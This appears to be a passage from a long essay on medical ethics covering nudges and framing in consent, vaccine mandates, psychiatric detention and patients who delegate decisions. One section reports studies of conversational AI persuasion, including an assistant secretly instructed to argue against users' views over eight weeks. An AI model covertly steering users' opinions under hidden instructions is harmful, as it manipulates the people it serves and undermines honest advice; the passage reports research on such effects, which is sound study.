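The term "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. They define it as a way of presenting options that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives (quoted in Dung 2025, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*).

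A default is what happens if a person does nothing, such as becoming an organ donor under an opt-out system. People tend to keep the default because changing it takes effort, they read it as a recommendation, or they have no firm view. Framing describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss, and people usually mind losses more. The order of a list matters because people often favour what comes first. A reminder, such as a text about a dental check-up, draws attention to something the person may already have meant to do, so it is the least controversial of the four.

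### Frames and ticked boxes

The best-known medical experiment on framing is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), by McNeil and colleagues. They asked participants to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors. Some read how many people out of 100 would live, and others read how many would die.

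| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 per cent of people chose radiation when they read survival figures and 44 per cent when they read death figures. They explain that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 per cent to nothing seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90 to 100 per cent. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors, so a doctor's own recommendation may also depend on which set of figures she read.

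McNeil's participants only imagined having cancer, but Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues studied seriously ill people making real decisions. For *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, they recruited 132 outpatients with incurable lung and chest diseases to complete an advance directive. One version of the form had comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had life-extending care, and a third had no box ticked. Patients could cross out the ticked option and choose another.

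Among patients who returned the form, 77 per cent chose comfort when it was the default, 61 per cent when there was no default and 43 per cent when the default was to extend life. More than a quarter never returned a completed form. If all of them count as not choosing comfort, the figures fall to 50, 47 and 31 per cent, and the gap between the two defaults shrinks from 34 points to 19. The pre-ticked option also came first on the list, so order may explain part of the difference.

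Defaults had a similar influence on Chinese cancer patients in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. About 33 per cent chose comfort care when it was the default, and 16 per cent did when a comparable form had no default.

Wording also matters outside forms. Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, asked people in Japan to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and that a doctor was discussing whether to attempt resuscitation. When the doctor mentioned that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53 per cent agreed to forgo it. When he mentioned instead that it might make her suffer more, 79 per cent did. Each group heard a fact that the other did not, so this was more than framing and came close to withholding information. In a second experiment everyone heard both facts, and agreement was 73 per cent with one order and 76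 per cent with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling people both facts removed most of the doctor's influence, at least in this case.

### How large the effects are

Few people have settled views about feeding tubes, which may be why defaults work so well on advance directives. The average nudge is probably much weaker. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of a population would choose an option without a nudge, and people's inclinations follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the proportion to about 67 per cent.

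But journals are more likely to publish successful experiments than failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, using several statistical models to correct for the missing failures. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise the proportion from 50 to only about 52 per cent. For health it fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, had the largest effect at 0.12, though the plausible range was zero to 0.43.

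Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may still work, because the results varied so much from study to study. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a Replication Index blog post, gives this variation more weight. It objects that the models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects, so an average near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as succeed. Yet 91 per cent of the published estimates were positive. If the models are right, researchers must have left a great many backfiring nudges unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot.

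Trials with complete records avoid this dispute. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two nudge units, covering 23 million people. Nudges do work on average, but the effect is small. Those in the units' trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

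Dung argues that the weakness of weak nudges counts against them, because the benefits shrink along with the effect while many of the moral objections do not. For example, a patient whose doctor secretly tried to steer her can complain about it even if the attempt failed.

### Whether a nudged patient has consented

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, and chooses those words because "10 out of 100 die" might put her off. She has capacity and what he says is true. According to Dung's summary, Simkulet thinks that informed consent requires the whole truth and that a nudging doctor often isn't really trying to tell it. Shlomo Cohen, in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), concedes that some nudges improperly exploit people's weaknesses but defends many others as a way to help patients without overriding them. Ploug and Holm, in *Doctors, Patients,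 and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, reply that existing defences of nudging do not protect autonomy well enough in the clinic.

A patient's consent is not invalid merely because she would have chosen differently under another description. In McNeil's experiment, presenting the outcomes as survival or mortality figures shifted the choice between surgery and radiation by 26 percentage points. If the survival figures invalidated the choice of surgery for people swayed by the framing, the mortality figures would equally invalidate their choice of radiation, and they could never consent to either. The surgeon was at fault because he picked the description for the answer it would produce, when he could have given the patient both.

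Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, examines three common tests of an acceptable nudge: it must be easy to resist, be transparent and not work through irrationality. In his example, Betty refuses surgery for early cervical cancer because she feels well and distrusts her doctor, who is black. Her medical team sends a white male nurse from her religious community, whom she would believe about anything, to tell her to take the evidence seriously. The nudge fails all three tests. But once Betty looks at the evidence, she makes up her own mind and agrees to surgery, and Kiener considers her consent valid.

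In Kiener's other example, Alan has publicly urged people to volunteer for medical research but has never volunteered himself. An investigator with a grudge surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what is happening, and the nudge can pass all three tests, yet his embarrassed "yes" looks like poor consent. Kiener concludes that a nudge undermines consent if it cannot be justified to the person being nudged.

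It is usually better to nudge patients towards the evidence than towards an answer. Betty's case supports this narrower rule, which doctors could apply more easily. But as Kiener points out, a doctor who follows it could still draw attention only to the favourable evidence.

### Unavoidable framing and the test of publicity

Defenders of nudging often say that doctors cannot avoid it, because some option has to come first on a form and a survival rate has to be stated somehow. Brooks (2013), in *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?*, concludes that the question is how to nudge, not whether to. According to *The Meta‐Nudge*, a response to this kind of argument, Cohen thinks that surgeons sometimes cannot avoid pushing patients towards or away from an operation.

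Defenders of nudging are right that no presentation is perfectly neutral, but this justifies fewer nudges than it seems to. A form has to list the options in some order, but it can leave every box blank for the patient to tick. A doctor who has to mention one figure first can still mention the other.

A useful test of a nudge is whether it would still be acceptable if the doctor disclosed it. *Ethics of Nudging in the COVID-19 Crisis* quotes Sunstein as saying that official nudging should be "transparent and open rather than hidden and covert". A default on an advance directive can probably pass this test. After patients had returned their forms, Halpern's team telephoned them, explained how the versions differed, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of the 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither altered the care he had chosen. One changed the person who would decide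 on his behalf, and the other never sent in a new form.

These findings ease the worry that patients resent defaults, but not the worry that defaults influence their choices. Patients with the comfort default and patients with the life-extending default chose differently, and both groups kept their choices after hearing why. They were also about equally satisfied with their planning two months later. By the time of the call, each patient's earlier choice had become a kind of default. Because the results were similar for both forms, they don't show which one gave patients the care they wanted.

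Telling patients about nudges beforehand would be a stricter test. *Choosing how to decide* proposes that doctors explain the nudges first and let patients at the end of life choose a style of decision-making that uses them, much as someone may agree to hypnosis. Many people might accept the offer. In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, 89 trainee doctors and 336 laypeople judged imaginary consultations about advanced cancer, and both groups rated those with a nudge more favourably than those without. Some intensive care doctors are warier. "We risk making the patient's decision for them," one said in *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*.

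### Persuasion by conversational AI

Unlike a ticked box, which is the same for everybody, an AI system can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people agreed with statements about British politics before and after a language model tried to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale than a written message from the same model, or 41 per cent further, which implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points.

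Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary assistant and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

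| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the assistant had few opportunities to attempt it. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their views only a little, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users were also slightly more likely than others to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

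These results are less reassuring for medicine than for politics. People rarely bring up basic income with a chatbot, but a patient who asks whether to have chemotherapy has raised the subject herself and wants to discuss it at length. Her situation resembles the open conversation, except that she may not know that the adviser favours one answer. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

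### Refusing an adviser who can change what one wants

A right to refuse helps a patient only if she still wants to refuse. In the earlier choice between removing the larynx and radiation, surgery is better for a patient if *v*, the value she puts on life without normal speech, is above 0.58. A patient whose *v* is 0.55 will turn surgery down. If an adviser persuades her to raise it to 0.62, she will ask for surgery without anyone having overruled her.

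Changing someone's values is not always wrong, and the Emanuels' deliberative doctor does it openly and by argument. Persuasion is more worrying when it would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. The chatbot in the open conversations argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, and it shifted the views of both groups. A supporter who changed her mind had heard a good case against the policy, but the chatbot would have argued for it if she had started as an opponent.

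The right to refuse still protects people in two ways. First, a patient who remains unpersuaded can say no. The open conversation shifted support by 21 points, which is a large effect, but it did not change most people's minds. Second, refusing for now gives a patient time. If more than half of the effect fades within a month, a patient who can wait, or consult an adviser with no stake in the answer, may return to her earlier view. But the effect only has to last until she signs the consent form, and some operations, such as removing the larynx, cannot be reversed. For decisions that are not urgent, a waiting period and an independent second opinion would therefore strengthen the protection that the right to refuse gives her.

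Voters have less protection of this kind because elections happen on a fixed day. The one-point shift from hidden persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. If it is real, it would change very few patients' decisions, but it would move about 100,000 votes in an electorate of ten million.

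## When medicine may compel: infectious disease and psychiatric detention

A patient can normally refuse treatment, however much others nudge or argue. She may lose some of that freedom if she could infect other people, or if she has a mental disorder that puts her or others at risk. In both situations, a doctor's opinion can lead to her detention. If the right to detain her came from the doctor's knowledge, these cases would be exceptions to the principle that knowing best gives nobody a right to command.

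### Jacobson's five dollars

Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in February 1902. State law allowed a town's board of health to require vaccination if it thought this necessary for public health or safety, and anyone over 21 who refused had to pay $5. The Cambridge board ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated, free of charge. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused even after the board's chairman warned him that he would be prosecuted.

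Jacobson offered the trial court evidence that vaccination often caused lasting injury and had made him very ill as a child. The judge excluded all of it as immaterial, and the court fined him $5 and ordered him held until he paid. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), with two justices dissenting.

Justice Harlan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rests on a community's right to defend itself against an epidemic. Most of Jacobson's evidence repeated the views of doctors who had no faith in vaccination. Harlan answered that the legislature must have known of this disagreement, and that lawmakers, not a jury, should choose between the two theories. He quoted a New York ruling that lawmakers may act on what the people believe promotes the common welfare, "whether it does in fact or not".

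On this reasoning, Jacobson's duty did not depend on the doctors being right. The board's power came from the statute. Its members' expertise was a reason to appoint them, as with Viehoff's expert office-holders, and Harlan presumed they had been chosen for their fitness to decide such questions.

A legislature that may act on a mistaken belief could do serious harm, so Harlan set limits. Courts could strike down a health law that had no "real or substantial relation" to public health, or that plainly invaded constitutional rights. They could also step in if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Harlan gave the example of an adult in such poor health that vaccination would be cruel. Jacobson had not offered to prove that he was medically unfit for vaccination in 1902. He also faced only a fine, and the statute did not provide for vaccinating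 him by force.

These limits failed in 1927, when the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* in *Buck v. Bell* to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Holmes thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. The comparison was poor because Buck threatened nobody with infection. The case shows what officials can justify once they replace a specific danger to others with a general appeal to the public good.

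### The Czech vaccination duty

In the Czech Republic, parents must have their children vaccinated against nine diseases whether or not there is an epidemic. Toebes explains in *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)* that six applicants challenged this duty. One was a father fined for not vaccinating his school-age children. The other applications concerned children who had lost access to nursery school.

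The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that compulsory childhood vaccination in the Czech Republic did not violate the right to private life, according to the press release *Court’s first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021). In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the Court emphasised that the system allowed exemptions, checked each child for medical reasons against vaccination and monitored the vaccines' safety. The fine was not excessive, and unvaccinated children could still go to primary school. The Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finds that a statutory vaccination duty did not breach* adds that nobody could be vaccinated by force.

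The Czech vaccination duty needs a broader justification than the Cambridge order did because it includes tetanus. People catch tetanus through wounds, not from each other, so the vaccine protects only the child who receives it. The state therefore has to justify that requirement by the child's own interests, as judges do when they order a transfusion for the child of a Jehovah's Witness.

*Mandatory vaccination and the infringement of children’s article 8 rights* criticises the judgment because the children suffered for their parents' failure to comply. A four-year-old who missed a vaccine because of her parents' decision also loses her nursery place. A fine would put the burden on the parents, but it would leave an unvaccinated child among other small children, whom exclusion is meant to protect.

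### Isolating a patient with tuberculosis

Mandates apply mostly to healthy people, but someone with infectious tuberculosis of the lungs can already infect others by coughing. Most patients take their tablets and stay at home until they are no longer infectious. If a patient in England insists on going to work before then, his doctor has no power to confine him.

Under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, the local council can apply to a magistrate for an order. The magistrate must be satisfied that a person has or may have an infection, that it could cause significant harm to human health, that the person might infect others, and that an order is necessary to remove or reduce that risk. The order can require the person to have a medical examination, stay away from work or remain in isolation in hospital. Detention lasts up to 28 days at a time, although a magistrate can extend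 it, and the person can ask the court to vary or end the order.

The law lets officials isolate an infectious patient to protect other people, but it leaves the decision about treatment to him. A magistrate cannot order him to take the tablets, so he may stay in isolation while refusing the treatment that would get him out.

European human rights law also requires officials to try less severe measures first. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for confining a man with HIV because the authorities had not shown that confinement was a last resort. Laws on isolation differ between countries, but they commonly allow it only when the person poses a risk to others, isolation is necessary, no less restrictive measure would be effective, and the decision can be reviewed.

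Doctors can help most in judging the first of these conditions. A laboratory can find the bacteria in a patient's sputum, and a specialist can estimate how likely he is to infect the people he works with. But if that chance is 2 per cent, laboratory tests can't determine whether it justifies confining him for a month.

### How one refusal affects other people

Epidemiologists write *R*<sub>0</sub> for the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction *s* of the population is susceptible and people mix at random, each case produces *R*<sub>0</sub> × *s* new ones on average. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens once the immune share of the population exceeds

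1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>.

This share is the herd immunity threshold. For measles, *R*<sub>0</sub> is often put at 12 to 18, and a value of 15 gives a threshold of about 93 per cent. Vaccination coverage has to be higher than the threshold because some vaccinated people do not become immune. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) gives the effectiveness of two doses as 97 per cent.

| *R*<sub>0</sub> | Share who must be immune | Two-dose coverage needed |
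|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% |

The director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) said that stopping measles takes at least 95 per cent vaccination coverage in every community.

Small changes in vaccination coverage matter a good deal near the threshold. According to Parkinson, coverage in American kindergartens fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 15 and a whole population had the same coverage and no other immunity, each case would lead to about 1.15 new ones at the earlier level and 1.56 at the later one. A single case would lead to about two cases in the fifth round of infection at the earlier level and nine at the later one. Real outbreaks can be worse, because unvaccinated families often live near one another.

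Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and 950 of them are vaccinated against measles. About 28 of the 950 will still be susceptible, along with the 50 who are unvaccinated, so each case leads to about 1.2 new ones. One more refusal raises that figure by only about 0.015, which will seldom decide whether there is an outbreak. But an unvaccinated child is about 33 times as likely as a vaccinated classmate to be susceptible. If measles reaches the school, she might infect others, including the 28 who are susceptible despite being vaccinated, whereas C's refusal of dialysis exposed nobody else to kidney disease.

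### Vaccine mandates in 2026

The United States had confirmed 6,943 measles cases by 3 December 2026, the most in any year since 1991 and about three times the total for 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) reported that 775 of those patients were hospitalised. About 97 per cent of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and the remaining 200 or so had been vaccinated. The federal count lists 12 deaths, but Parkinson notes that state health departments count at least 15. On 17 November the country lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000, because the same strain had circulated for at least a year, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026).

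States can require vaccination for school, but they disagree about who should be exempt. New York ended its religious exemption in 2019 after a large measles outbreak. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that in six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was concentrated, up to 20 per cent of students had religious exemptions. Three Amish schools that admitted unvaccinated children challenged the law after the state fined them a total of $118,000.

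In December 2025 the US Supreme Court set aside a ruling against the Amish that had upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, and told the appeals court to reconsider the case. The Supreme Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding such a mandate, according to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*. The appeals court ruled against the Amish again in June 2026.

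The Supreme Court has since turned down two parents who sought urgent vaccine exemptions for their sons. One was a Catholic mother in New York, whose case Mark reported in September in *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y* (2026). The other, James Childs, wanted his son to start eighth grade in Maine without all the required vaccines. Maine had ended religious exemptions, a decision approved by 71 per cent of voters, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). The Court rejected Childs's request in a brief, unsigned order on 3 December, but his lawsuit continues (Inquisitr, *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption*, 2026), so the constitutional question is not fully settled.

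Florida has moved in the other direction. In August its health department proposed to stop requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated against hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib and pneumococcal disease, according to Sheridan (2026), in *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*. The proposal did not cover measles. CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools* reported that it would also extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs. The department paused the plan in October after opponents filed a legal petition, according to Pedersen (2026), in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*.

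### Informed consent as an argument against mandates

Opponents often say that mandates violate informed consent. One prominent group that sues over vaccine rules calls itself the Informed Consent Action Network.

Critics of vaccine mandates are right that mandates put pressure on people. A mother who agrees to a vaccine only because her daughter will otherwise be kept out of school has not chosen freely, and a doctor who invented such a threat to get her signature would invalidate her consent. Supporters of mandates should admit this pressure and defend it openly. Mandates also do not excuse doctors from disclosing a vaccine's side effects, and a school entry rule does not authorise a clinic to vaccinate a child whose parents still refuse. But informed consent concerns what is done to the patient, so it does not settle whether an unvaccinated child may share a classroom with other children.

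A careful opponent of vaccine mandates can accept all the epidemiology and still object that an injection enters a healthy body and cannot be undone, while an unvaccinated child is not infectious and may never be. One refusal barely changes the risk of an outbreak. States could try improving access to clinics, sending reminders, or keeping unvaccinated children at home only during outbreaks. The burden of mandates also falls heavily on a few people, such as the Amish families who say that the fines threaten to close their schools. Childs added that Maine exempts some children on medical grounds, and these children can spread measles just as easily.

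Supporters can reply that every refusal looks harmless when considered alone. If one family may claim an exemption because it adds very little to the risk, so may every other family, and then the protection disappears. Babies too young for the vaccine and people with weakened immune systems cannot make up for that loss themselves. Religious exemptions in New York outnumbered medical ones, which protect children whom the vaccine could harm, by five to one. In *Jacobson*, Harlan similarly denied that one person or a minority should be able to "dominate the majority" by refusing.

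For measles the supporters have the better argument, at least while coverage is below the threshold and the virus is circulating. Their argument is much weaker for a disease that does not spread between people. Mandates that punish refusal with a small fine or exclusion from school are also easier to defend than vaccination by force, because a determined parent can still refuse. (Some other public health measures, such as adding fluoride to the water supply, leave individuals no practical way to opt out.)

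### Detention for a mental disorder

Mental health law goes further than the law on infection, because it allows compulsion even when the patient is the only person in danger. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, which applies in England and Wales, a hospital can detain someone whose mental disorder is serious enough to warrant it, if this is necessary for the patient's own health or safety or to protect others. The test does not depend on the patient's capacity to decide about treatment, so a woman who understands her depression and can weigh the arguments for going into hospital may still be detained if she refuses.

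Normally two doctors examine the patient and recommend detention. An approved mental health professional, usually a social worker and never a doctor, then decides whether to make the application. Detention lasts up to 28 days for assessment, or up to six months at first for treatment, which can be renewed. Patients can appeal to a tribunal of a judge, a psychiatrist and a third member with relevant experience. The tribunal must discharge the patient if the grounds for detention are not met.

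A case from 1993 shows how differently the law treats physical and mental illness. A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, a patient at the high-security Broadmoor hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. A surgeon gave him a 15 per cent chance of survival without the operation. The man had delusions of an international career in medicine, but the High Court found that he understood the decision and upheld his refusal. Yet the law allowed his psychiatrists to treat his schizophrenia without his consent, even if he had the capacity to refuse that treatment.

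Critics say that mental health law discriminates against psychiatric patients. A man with diabetes who has capacity may refuse insulin and die at home, but a man with bipolar disorder can be made to take medication even if he has capacity and is in less danger. George Szmukler, a psychiatrist, and John Dawson, a lawyer, have proposed a single law for all patients that would allow treatment without consent only if the patient lacked capacity. Northern Ireland passed legislation on this model in 2016 but has brought only part of it into force.

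Defenders of separate mental health laws can argue that a capacity assessment may miss what is wrong. Someone with severe depression may explain the risks of suicide perfectly well and still be unable to imagine feeling better, and the wish to die often passes. Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that the great majority did not later kill themselves. This supports stopping someone for a short time, which a soft paternalist can also accept in order to find out whether the choice is voluntary. It is a much weaker reason for detaining a person for six months after repeated assessments have found that she has capacity. (A patient who has asked in advance to be detained during a future episode is in a different position.)

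Detaining psychiatric patients as a danger to others raises a separate problem of equality. The law does not usually detain people without a mental disorder for violence they might commit, even if they have a drinking problem and a history of fights. The state does confine some tuberculosis patients because they might infect others, but a laboratory can test for tuberculosis far more reliably than a psychiatrist can predict violence or suicide.

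Rare events are hard to predict even with a good method. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients would seriously harm themselves in the next month, and that psychiatrists identify 80 of them and correctly clear 90 per cent of everyone else. They would also wrongly identify 990 people. If a hospital detained everyone they identified, it would detain about 13 patients for each one who would otherwise have seriously harmed themselves.

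### The 2025 reforms and the limits of expert power

The Mental Health Act 2025 amends the 1983 Act, and its changes take effect in stages. It raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm to the patient or someone else, and requires decision-makers to consider how likely that harm is and how soon it might happen. The first period of detention for treatment falls from six months to three. Patients will be able to choose a "nominated person" to look after their interests, a role that the 1983 Act gives automatically to a relative. Outside the criminal justice system, autism or a learning disability will no longer justify detention for treatment on its own.

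The reforms make detention harder to impose, but they keep the power to detain a patient who has capacity. The objection about unequal treatment therefore still applies, though probably to fewer people.

Expertise alone does not give doctors the right to compel patients in either area. Medical evidence establishes that a legal condition is met, for example that a man's tuberculosis is infectious or that a woman has severe depression, but a public body creates and limits the power to act on that evidence. A magistrate can refuse to isolate a patient whom a specialist considers dangerous, and a social worker can decline to apply for detention after two doctors have recommended it.

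Psychiatrists have more direct power than specialists in infectious disease. Once a patient is detained for treatment, the psychiatrist in charge can usually begin medication against her will without asking a court. But Parliament gave psychiatrists that power and can take it away, which it could not do if the power came from their knowledge. A system that predicted suicide perfectly would spare the 990 people in the example from wrongful detention, but Parliament would still have to decide whether to let doctors detain the other 100 if they had the capacity to refuse.

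## Patients who would rather not decide

When a patient would rather leave a decision to her doctor, the doctor can make it without compelling her. The right to refuse protects people who want to decide for themselves, but many ill people do not want to, and some critics think medical ethics has turned this protection into an unwelcome duty.

### What patients say they want

In 2002, researchers asked 2,765 American adults how they liked to make medical decisions. Ninety-six per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Women, healthier people and people with more education were more likely to want an active role.

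Later studies usually sort patients by whether they want to decide themselves (active), decide with the doctor (shared) or leave the decision to the doctor (passive). The proportion in each group varies a good deal with the illness and the country.

| Patients | Active | Shared | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients, medians from 31 studies | 25% | 46% | 27% |
| 200 people with advanced cancer in Jordan | 24.5% | 35% | 40.5% |
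| 71 kidney transplant recipients | 48% | 44% | 8% |

The medians come from *Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement in decision making* (2021), the Jordanian figures from *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, and the transplant figures from *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*. Transplant recipients have usually lived with their illness for years, which may be why so few want the doctor to decide.

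Older research often found that elderly patients preferred a passive role. But *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023), which combined 33 studies of 17,197 patients, found no difference between people above and below 65. It also found that patients had come to want a more active role over the previous decade.

*Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often choose a passive role when asked about decisions in general than when asked about a specific treatment. People may also misjudge what they will want when they are ill. *Translation and cultural adaption of the control preference scale* reports that 67 per cent of healthy Danes had said they would want a passive role in acute care, but only 21.9 per cent of acute patients in a Danish hospital did. The two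 surveys were several years apart, so attitudes may have changed. Even so, the American figure of 52 per cent probably overstates how many patients would hand over a particular decision, because it came from general questions to the public.

Some patients who seem passive may not know they have a decision to make. *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, a review of older people with early cancer, describes a study in which 78 per cent felt they had no choice about their treatment. That is a failure of disclosure and should not count as a wish to delegate.

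Surveys are a poor guide to how involved any one patient wants to be. A doctor who assumed that every cancer patient wanted to share the decision would be wrong about more than half of them. Asking a patient once may not be enough, since *Practical recommendations for the implementation of shared decision-making in multiple myeloma care* found that the wish to be involved can change over the course of an illness.

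### Whether patients have a duty to decide

Carl Schneider, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against what he called mandatory autonomy in *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998). This is the view that patients ought to make their own medical decisions even when they would prefer not to. Sick people are often tired, frightened and in pain, and the decisions are technically hard. A patient may sensibly conclude that her doctor will choose better than she can, or prefer to spend her remaining energy on her family.

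Even patients who know a great deal about their illness may want to delegate decisions about it. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, developed cancer in the part of the body he specialised in. He knew as much about it as almost anyone, but conflicting advice from colleagues about further treatment left him and his family distraught. A friend told him he needed a doctor. He found one, let that doctor decide, and described the relief as immense.

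One argument for mandatory autonomy comes from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who held that autonomous people should not do things merely because an authority has told them to. Wolff was writing about the state, but Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, consider what his view would mean for patients, who could take expert advice but would have to make every decision themselves. Davies and Parker reply that a duty to think for oneself is least plausible for choices that mainly affect the chooser, and that people already let lawyers and financial managers act for them. They also reject the idea that a patient who delegates must think herself incompetent. A diner who can't choose from the menu may ask a friend to order without losing standing.

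A more common answer to Schneider is that informed consent is a patient's right, not a duty, so she may use it to let someone else choose. This gives Schneider most of what he wanted, but doctors still have to find out who wants to delegate without suggesting to nervous patients that they should.

In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), Onora O'Neill argued that what people call patient autonomy is often little more than accepting or refusing what a doctor offers, and that bioethics had prized individual choice while neglecting the trust on which medicine depends. Much ordinary care does depend on trust. Every day, nurses take blood from patients who ask no questions, and Eyal agrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a busy nurse does not owe each of them a long account of the remote risks of a clean needle.

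Patients can trust the wrong person. Nadine Montgomery had no reason to suspect that her obstetrician was keeping a serious risk from her. O'Neill can accept this, because she wants patients to place trust where it is deserved and keeps consent as a safeguard against deceit and coercion. Her argument supports having fewer forms and more reliable doctors, but it does not show that a patient should have to keep obeying a doctor she has stopped trusting.

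### Deciding with a family

Defenders of relational autonomy say the usual picture of consent leaves out the people around the patient. They think people form their values, and learn to act on them, through relationships, so a woman who talks a decision over with her sister is no less autonomous for it. Some patients in *Cultural and religious influences on shared decision-making in treatment escalation planning*, particularly those from African and South Asian backgrounds, wanted a trusted relative to speak for them and to be there when the news was bad. Others thought the decision was too great a responsibility for doctors alone, and wanted the family to share it so that nobody could blame the doctors afterwards.

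Doctors can meet these wishes by inviting the sister in and allowing more time, without letting her overrule the patient. Relational theories also give doctors a reason to be careful, since relationships can damage a person's ability to decide as well as support it. English judges took account of this in *Re T*, the case of the woman who refused blood after time alone with her mother.

Ruiping Fan and other philosophers who draw on Confucian thought would go further and give the decision to the family. They see illness as happening to a household, whose members will nurse the patient and often pay for her treatment. They think the family should reach a harmonious decision, guided by a shared understanding of her good, and spare her the burden of choosing while she is ill. Something like this is ordinary practice in parts of China. *Hospice preference of the family decision-makers for cancer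 patients in China*, a study in Shanghai, explains that relatives usually decide for cancer patients, even when patients have capacity. When a patient comes into hospital, the doctor asks the family to name a "primary decision-maker", who signs the documents.

Chinese patients themselves seem to want something in between. Yan, Wang and Jin (2025) surveyed 1,422 people with cancer at four hospitals. They found that 93 per cent strongly wanted information and 61.7 per cent strongly wanted control over the decision. About three-quarters expected their family to take part on equal terms with them. Among the rest, more expected the family to lead than expected to lead themselves, which gives Fan some support, but few patients wanted anyone to decide alone. The survey included only people who knew where their cancer was, so it excluded patients whose families had hidden the diagnosis from them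 entirely.

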